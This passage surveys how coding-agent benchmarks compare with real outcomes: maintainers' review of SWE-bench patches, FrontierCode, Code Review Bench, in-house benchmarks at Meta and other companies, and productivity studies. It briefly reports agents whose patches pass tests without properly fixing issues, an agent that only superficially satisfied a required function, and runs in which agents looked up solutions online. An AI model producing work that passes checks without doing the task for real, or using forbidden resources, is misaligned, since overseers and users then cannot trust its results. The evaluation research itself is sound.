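Averaged over the five models, maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the tests' pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that about 58% of the patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that had passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR summarises this as roughly half. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) gives a pre-adjustment range of half to two thirds, depending on the model.

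Dividing by 0.68 is correct only if maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept 10% of bad patches, the formula for grader errors implies that an observed acceptance rate of 34% means (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, of the patches were good, rather than 50%. But if maintainers accepted some of the human-written changes because they recognised them, the 68% is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

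The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% range is about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even a baseline of 54% would raise the average adjusted score only to about 42%, still well below 58%.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. That is surprisingly few, given how many overly strict tests OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, and METR had not chosen the patches at random. But even if maintainers would accept a tenth of the failing patches, their average acceptance rate would rise by only about 4 points.

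### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of problems in the patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the extra passing patches were badly written, so the acceptance rate hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

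METR's estimates of each model's *time horizon* show that these differences affect the ranking. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
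| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first on both measures, but GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. The figures in minutes are rough, because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are similar in length and METR had to extrapolate.

Some of the rejections may reflect only taste. Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". Opinion clearly plays a part, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged. But opinion can't explain the whole gap. METR also counted the patches that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a low bar that about 85% of the human-written changes met. Even by this standard,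 the models' unadjusted scores were 23.8 points below their test scores.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the difference between them may come from the reviewers.

METR warns against treating the study as a contest between people and AI, because the human developers could revise their work after reviewers commented, while the agents had one attempt. The results therefore apply to an agent's first attempt without feedback, and a developer who sends a patch back with two comments may get one that can be merged. METR also expects that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems.

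### Whether acceptance is rising

Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. METR calls this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

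*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, makes the stronger claim that acceptance hasn't risen since early 2025. It fits a rising line, a single step up and a flat line to METR's data with one model left out, then uses each fit to predict that model's acceptance rate. The flat line had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

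This is a small difference, equivalent to typical errors of about 10 points for the flat line and 11 for the rising one. With only five models, a flat line may predict best because there is too little data to estimate a slope. METR's data show no clear rise after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the post says, but they are too limited to support its conclusion that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

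Readers of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong objected that METR's sample mixed AI developers' top models with mid-range ones, and that many programmers had noticed a jump with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which METR hadn't tested. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* also notes that much of the enthusiasm for AI coding in early 2026 was about newer models. Repeating the study could settle the matter, but METR's *Notes* listed no repeat as of mid-November 2026.

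The nearest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks built with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who wrote down what they would require before merging a solution. The benchmark checks each patch against these requirements using tests, limits on the size of the change and a judge model. A patch that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the requirements it meets.

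In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each multi-line warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. This doesn't affect the output now, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the other lines would be missing from it. The patch would pass an ordinary test of the output, but it gets a zero on FrontierCode.

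Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. If it ran at the same effort setting each time, it must have scored about 87% on the easiest 50. The score depends too much on the choice of tasks to be compared with METR's acceptance rates. The maintainers also didn't review the patches, so FrontierCode tests whether agents meet written standards rather than whether a maintainer would accept their patches. Cognition has since revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version gives a zero to runs in which the agent looked up solutions online, and the public leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

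### Ranking tools that review code

AI review tools read a proposed code change and post comments about possible problems. Hidden tests can't measure whether a comment is useful, so Zhang and colleagues' Code Review Bench, released in November 2026, measures the tools in two ways. In the offline part, every tool reviews the same 50 pull requests, in which experts have labelled 136 issues. The online part uses real pull requests on GitHub and counts a comment as useful if the developer acted on it.

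The online part automatically collects merged pull requests on which a review tool commented. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, lists the tool's suggestions and the problems the developer dealt with afterwards, then matches the two lists. In more than half of the more than 500,000 pull requests processed so far, nobody commented or changed the code after the tool's review, so the default scores leave those out.

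The benchmark reports three measures:

- *Precision* is the share of the tool's suggestions that the developer acted on.
- *Recall* is the share of the problems the developer dealt with that the tool had pointed out.
- *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two.

Suppose a tool makes ten suggestions. The developer acts on six of them and fixes twelve problems in all, including those six. Precision is 60%, recall is 50% and F1 is about 55%. In the offline part, the experts' list replaces the problems the developer fixed.

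Tools that post fewer comments tend to have higher precision and lower recall. On GitHub, Greptile had a precision of 73% and a recall of 37%, compared with 55% and 50% for CodeRabbit. CodeRabbit had the lowest precision of the 11 tools compared but the second-highest F1.

### Agreement on precision but not on F1

The researchers track 25 tools, of which 18 have enough data to score and 15 appear on the online leaderboard. They could compare online and offline rankings for 11.

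| Measure | Rank correlation between online and offline | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.019 |
| Recall | 0.53 | 0.096 |
| F1 | −0.05 | 0.873 |

A rank correlation of 0.69 typically means that about three quarters of the pairs of tools are in the same order in both rankings. With only 11 tools, its 95% range runs from 0.12 to 0.94, so the offline ranking is useful for separating the most precise tools from the least precise, but not for choosing between tools ranked next to each other.

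Zhang and colleagues had expected precision to carry over between the two parts because both penalise comments of little value. Developers ignore such comments, and experts don't list the problems those comments raise. Recall depends more on who decides what counts as a problem. Developers fix what matters to them at the time, while experts try to list every problem, including ones a developer might reasonably put off.

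This explanation is plausible, but the data don't clearly show that precision transfers better than recall. With 11 tools, correlations of 0.69 and 0.53 could easily differ by chance. It is more puzzling that F1 shows no agreement at all, since it is calculated from precision and recall, which both show some.

The reason is that F1 depends mostly on whichever ingredient is lower. On GitHub, that is usually recall, because developers deal with problems the tools didn't mention. Offline, precision is usually lower, because tools raise many points that aren't on the experts' list. An invented pair of tools shows how this can reverse a ranking:

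| Tool | Online precision | Online recall | Online F1 | Offline precision | Offline recall | Offline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 75% | 35% | 48% | 50% | 45% | 47% |
| Talkative | 55% | 50% | 52% | 30% | 60% | 40% |

The tool that comments less has higher precision in both settings, and the one that comments more has higher recall in both, but their ranking by F1, which combines precision and recall, reverses between the settings. In the real data, agreement between the rankings rises from −0.05 to 0.55 when the combined score gives precision more weight.

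The experts' list also has gaps. Zhang and colleagues found 41 concerns missing from it that at least three independent tools had reported, including an off-by-one error reported by ten tools. A manual check confirmed that many of the most common concerns were genuine bugs, although some of the others may be misconceptions that the tools share. The offline benchmark counts a report of a bug missing from the list as an error, which lowers the tool's precision. All 20 tools checked missed the same six listed issues, but four of these were minor points of style that an experienced reviewer would probably skip.

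Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark. Two work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools the benchmark ranks and whose earlier data went into its offline part. The researchers have published the offline set and a sample of the online data, so outsiders can check at least part of the work.

### What developers' actions leave out

A developer who ignores a comment may think it is wrong, agree but have no time to act on it, or plan to fix the problem in a later pull request. Code Review Bench counts the comment as useless in all three cases. The tool may also get no credit for a comment if a human reviewer raises the same point.

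Problems that both the tool and the developer miss don't count. Suppose a tool points out three spelling mistakes but misses a flaw that lets strangers read customers' invoices. If the developer corrects the spelling and also misses the flaw, the tool's precision and recall are both 100%. The offline part can reveal such a failure if the experts noticed the flaw.

To check whether developers' actions were related to the quality of the comments, experts assessed 150 comments without knowing how the developers had responded. They judged that 61% identified real problems. Tools with a higher share of comments judged accurate also tended to have higher online precision, with a rank correlation of 0.69, although some tools had only six or seven comments in the sample.

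Online scores also depend on where people use each tool. Average F1 falls from 62.5% for changes of up to 50 lines to 34.8% for changes of 1,000 lines or more, so a tool that mostly reviews small changes has an advantage. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted precision for size and eight other factors, the tools' ranking stayed similar (correlation of 0.86), though GitHub's Copilot moved from slightly below average to slightly above.

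Merged code may still not do what its author promised. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the changes also passed on the old code, so they were little help in confirming an improvement. Maintainers' acceptance is therefore a useful standard for style and fit with the project, but a weak one for properties they don't measure before merging.

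### When a benchmark result predicts acceptance

In both studies, the benchmark predicted developers' decisions better when it penalised the same faults that developers did. SWE-bench's tests ignore how code is written, so GPT-5's score did not indicate how poorly its patches would do with maintainers. The two rankings agree best on precision, which penalises unwanted comments both offline and on GitHub.

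Even when offline and online results rank tools in a similar order, their scores can differ. Median precision was 63% online but 44.5% among commercial tools on the offline set. A team therefore can't use a tool's offline precision to predict what share of its comments developers will act on. It also can't treat a SWE-bench Verified score as the share of patches that maintainers will merge.

Benchmarks may be better at detecting improvements in one product than at comparing different products. Zhang and colleagues compared offline scores from before and after five shifts in tools' online F1. The offline score moved in the same direction as the online score all five times, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and in four cases the two changes were within 3 points of each other. F1 rankings of different tools disagree mainly because some tools comment more readily than others,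 and an update to a single tool may not change this much.

How a product presents a model's work also affects what users accept. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports experiments on the code suggestions that Copilot displays while a programmer types. With the model unchanged, people dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped bringing back ones they had already ignored. Dismissals were 10.1% lower with a new model and other changes to the editor, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

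*PersonaCodeBench* (2026) cites Copilot Arena, a study in which developers chose between two models' suggestions in their own editors. The models ranked differently by developers' choices than on offline tests, and delays affected whether developers accepted a suggestion. A benchmark that grades only the suggested code doesn't measure whether the suggestion appears before the programmer has typed the line.

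## Agents in production: how real use differs from benchmark tasks

Companies that run agents for staff or customers have to choose a model and decide whether each update is an improvement. Benchmarks could help with both, but most teams that researchers have interviewed judge their agents in other ways, partly because no public benchmark resembles their work.

### How companies judge their own agents

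Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. Only 86 of the survey responses were about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so the main findings come from different samples.

| Finding | Sample |
|---|---|
| 75% evaluated their agent without a benchmark set | The 20 teams interviewed |
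| 68% of agents took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in | 60 systems in the survey |
| 74% used human evaluation | 31 systems in the survey |

In the paper's survey, 74% of teams reported using human evaluation, 52% model judges and 42% fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% figure does not establish the abstract's claim that these teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation.

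The teams without a benchmark set relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. Some had little choice, including a team whose agent helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. No public data existed for testing the agent, and the team sometimes learns of a mistake only when an approval is late or somebody loses money. Another team builds voice agents with different tools and dialogue for each client, so a single benchmark wouldn't fit every client. Coding agents are easier to test because teams can compile the code and run tests.

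The short runs also limit what these companies can learn from public benchmarks. Toolathlon's tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls, and SWE-bench Pro allows up to 250 turns, all without help. If an engineer approves an agent's plan after five steps, the company needs to know whether the plan is right and whether the engineer would notice if it weren't, and scores for unassisted work don't measure either.

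Pan and colleagues recruited people through their professional networks, a university course and industry events, so the percentages don't represent all companies. The percentages are also from 2025, and companies may let newer models work alone for longer.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies whose product is an AI agent. Seventeen had little confidence that model updates made their products better, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because a newer one had broken their agent's workflow. A new model can therefore score higher than its predecessor on every public benchmark and still be a worse choice for a product built around the old one.

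### Conversations instead of a single issue

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) analysed 4,782 sessions with the coding agent in JetBrains' code editors. About half the sessions had a single user message. A third had three or more, and these contained roughly 70% of the 14,000 or so messages.

A model sorted the messages into 16 types, and the researchers applied the same method to the tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

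| Type of request | SWE-bench Pro tasks | JetBrains messages |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

"Everything else" includes explaining code, planning, reviewing changes and running commands, and users often switched between them within a session. An engineer might ask how a program rounds invoice totals, have the agent plan a change, correct the plan, ask for the code and then request a review. On SWE-bench Pro, the agent would get one complete description and submit one patch, and only the patch would count. In real use, if the agent misunderstood the rounding, the engineer might act on its wrong explanation before it had written any code.

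The exact percentages are uncertain, since three models agreed on only 76.1% of the labels and the researchers had no large set of human labels to check them against. The one-message format is realistic for half of the sessions, but users' first messages average 31 words, much shorter than SWE-bench Pro's instructions.

Slinko and colleagues split the instructions for 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into as many as three messages and ran four models on both versions to test whether the format matters. Splitting the instructions roughly doubled the cost but didn't consistently change the share of tasks solved. They ran each condition only three times and did no significance tests, so a small effect on success is still possible.

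The experiment tests only the mildest way in which a conversation differs from an issue. It used messages that were fixed in advance and together contained every original requirement. Real users forget requirements, change their minds and react to what the agent has just done.

Slinko and colleagues also found that the mix of requests differed across three public collections of coding sessions. They conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everyone, and that designers should choose a group of users and match the benchmark to them. This makes sense for a company testing its own product, but if every company did it, buyers would have no common test for comparing products.

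### Turning coding sessions into repeatable tests

Meta has built a benchmark from its own developers' requests. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe an automated process that works as follows:

1. It collects requests that developers typed to Meta's coding assistant, each paired with the change the developer then merged. It skips changes that came from more than one conversation.
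2. It removes requests that tests can't grade, such as a request to explain some code. It also removes automated messages and any request that names the finished change, because the agent could look that change up.
3. It undoes the change in the current version of the code. Going back to the old version, as SWE-bench does, is impractical because Meta's search tools and compilers support only recent code.
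4. It asks Meta's build system for existing tests that the change probably affects.
5. An agent reads these tests and drops the unrelated ones.
6. It runs each remaining test three times without the change and keeps the test if the third run fails. The first two runs are warm-ups, since tests often fail at first because of the computer's setup.

The process reduced tens of thousands of changes to 132 tasks, which make up a benchmark called Harvest. The requests keep the developers' own wording, such as "you can check this file and make it working the same way". Most tasks are in programming languages other than Python, the only language in SWE-bench.

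Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about one percentage point of one another, a difference of little more than one task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower. Meta could use this result to rule out the weaker models but not to choose among the top three.

Harvest also helped determine whether to give the agent notes that Meta's developers had written about their code. No public benchmark could be used to determine this. With a basic scaffold, the notes raised the solve rate by 6.4 points and made runs about 32% slower. With a better scaffold, they didn't help, apparently because its tools already supplied the same information.

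Every task in Harvest comes from a session that ended in a merged change. This excludes requests that the assistant couldn't handle, so the scores probably overstate how often agents succeed in everyday use at Meta. Harvest also leaves out conversations with several messages, documentation, and changes that affect only a program's appearance. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining requests are probably clearer than usual.

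The tests may also be too weak to catch incomplete solutions, because at least half of the tasks have only one test that fails before the change and passes after it. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the automated decisions. They agreed with 87 of 100 decisions about requests and 43 of 50 about whether a test was relevant, but they didn't check whether a wrong patch could pass.

Outsiders can't run Harvest because it contains Meta's private code. Meta has to replace tasks regularly because later edits to the code make some of the old changes impossible to undo cleanly. Replacing them protects against contamination, but scores from different versions are comparable only on the tasks they share. Other companies can copy the method. Jha and colleagues have published the instructions to the models and the rules for human reviewers.

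### Turning companies' requirements into tasks

AlphaEval contains 94 tasks based on work that seven companies wanted agents to do. Partner companies were recruited, and each one's needs were identified and turned into tasks with files and grading criteria. The tasks were then tested and revised. They cover six occupational fields, including human resources and technology research.

This method can include work that no agent has yet done successfully, which Meta's can't. It also doesn't require publishing users' conversations, though companies may still have to remove confidential details from the files. But people have to decide and write down what counts as a good result, while Meta's process reuses existing tests.

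AlphaEval's tasks keep some of the vagueness of the original requests. As a hypothetical example, a recruitment firm might ask for the ten best candidates for a job and assume the list will leave out people it has already rejected. As with Toolathlon's vague requests, grading an agent on this unstated condition is fair only if it can find the earlier rejections in the files.

Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of a model and a commercial agent product. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100, while the same model scored 53.45 in Codex. A company that chooses a model from a public ranking could therefore see it score about 11 points lower in one product than in another.

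Scores also differed by field, from 30.0 in human resources to 62.0 in technology research. Each field has about 16 tasks on average, so a few unusually hard ones could explain much of this gap. The fields also use different mixes of graders, such as model judges, stored answers and automated tests, so the same score may not represent the same quality of work in different fields.

A third method lets researchers publish tasks based on private conversations. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, reduced users' chats to anonymous summaries, looked for common kinds of work and recreated them in open-source projects. They added tasks from interviews with programmers about their work that day or the day before. The public set has only 16 scenarios, all in Java, and model judges produce most of the score. The researchers' employer, Explyt, makes a coding assistant and runs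 the benchmark every night to check whether a change to the assistant has broken anything. In one case, the company traced a crash to a fault in how the assistant ran several tools at once. A small benchmark can be useful for finding such faults even if it can't rank the best models reliably.

### Testing on live requests

A company can also test a new agent on live requests, through an A/B test or a shadow deployment. In a shadow deployment, the new agent works on the same requests as the current one, but users see only the current agent's answers. The comparison of speed, risk and repeatability below mostly follows Jha and colleagues.

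| Method | Speed | Main cost | Risk to users | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | Fast | Building and maintaining tasks | None | Yes, on the same tasks |
| Shadow deployment | Depends on the number of requests | Running two agents and grading the unseen answers | None, if the new agent can't change anything | No |
| A/B test | Often weeks | Engineers' time and enough users | Some users get a worse agent | No |

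A/B tests are slow because small improvements are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose users accept 60% of an agent's answers, and a new version would raise this to 62%. A company would need about 9,300 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 1,000 requests a day in total, that would take almost three weeks, or longer if many requests come from the same people. A rise to 70% would take less than a day to detect.

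An offline benchmark is faster, but it doesn't solve this problem unless it has thousands of tasks. On Harvest's 132 tasks, a two-point difference amounts to fewer than three tasks.

Shadow deployment protects users but can't show how they would have reacted to the new agent. It also works poorly for conversations. If the current agent asks an airline customer for a booking number and the new one asks for a surname, the customer's next message answers only the current agent's question. And if the new agent has permission to issue refunds, it must issue them in a copy of the system, or the customer could be paid twice.

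The methods work best in sequence. A benchmark can eliminate versions that are clearly worse, and a shadow deployment can reveal crashes, high costs and odd requests that the benchmark doesn't include. The company can then save the A/B test for the few versions that remain. The test should still start with a small share of users, because an agent that helps slightly more people may also make a rare but expensive mistake.

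### More code, less human review

Even an agent that does well in these tests may not help a company produce more. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. They had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

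The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

To estimate AI's part in this, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This gives an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at once, and whether AI caused it can't be determined from the data. The 1.5 estimate is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

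The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the reversal rate doesn't measure whether the code is harder to maintain or has bugs nobody has noticed yet.

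Review has declined at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them connected with AI. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests written with AI and to 46% on other pull requests, so reviewers seem to be reading both kinds less closely.

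Developers' decisions to merge code are a less reliable standard for judging benchmarks when no one has read the code carefully. METR's maintainers carefully read patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and rejected about half of them. If a company merges most changes after an automated review, its merge rate is weaker evidence of their quality.

### From 180% more coding activity to 30% more releases

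Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for effects of AI tools on the software that developers released. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had started using AI tools, and matched each with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

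Their measure of coding activity is the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code. These are the estimated effects about five to seven months after developers adopted each kind of tool:

| Kind of tool | Commits | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as people type | +36% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents that a developer supervises | +109% | +26% | +20% |
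| Agents that work alone | +34% | +14% | Not measured |
| Total, rounded | +180% | +50% | +30% |

The gap between 180% and 30% is very large, but it is slightly exaggerated because the first figure includes agents that work alone and the second doesn't. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 145%. The totals also add up effects on different people, including autocomplete users from 2022 and agent users from 2025, so no single group of developers had a measured gain of 180%. The release figures cover only developers who had published releases before adopting the tool.

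Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent writing code, and AI makes that part three times as fast. The release then takes about 73 hours, which allows 36% more releases in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 60 hours would limit the increase to 67%.

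The number of new apps rose in most of the four online stores the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, where more code could be useful without a public release.

### Why these studies don't test benchmarks

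Both studies measure what happened when people started using AI tools. Testing a benchmark would require comparing several agents with known scores to see whether the higher-scoring ones led to more useful work. The records in He and colleagues' study don't show which model a developer was using. Demirer and colleagues can separate some products, and commits rose by 199% among Claude Code users and 43% among users of GitHub's supervised agent. However, developers chose their own tools, so the gap may reflect differences between the developers rather than the products.

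The most direct evidence in either study is what changed when new models were released. Among developers who had adopted Claude Code early, the gain in commits rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. At the company He and colleagues studied, people who used AI gained no more after that release than those who didn't. These findings don't necessarily conflict. Few developers at the company still worked without AI by then, and the study's method can't detect an improvement that reached everyone at once, for example through better automated reviews. The rise among Claude Code users is also a single case of a better model coinciding with more activity, and it was measured in commits rather than finished software.

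The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring useful output because reviewers judge whether a client would accept the finished project, but it doesn't measure agents' work inside a client's business either. A direct test would randomly assign similar requests to models with different benchmark scores, then measure how much of the work the company kept and how much time people spent correcting it. The test would need more than a few models, because with only three, the ranking by benchmark score would match the ranking by workplace results by chance one time in six.
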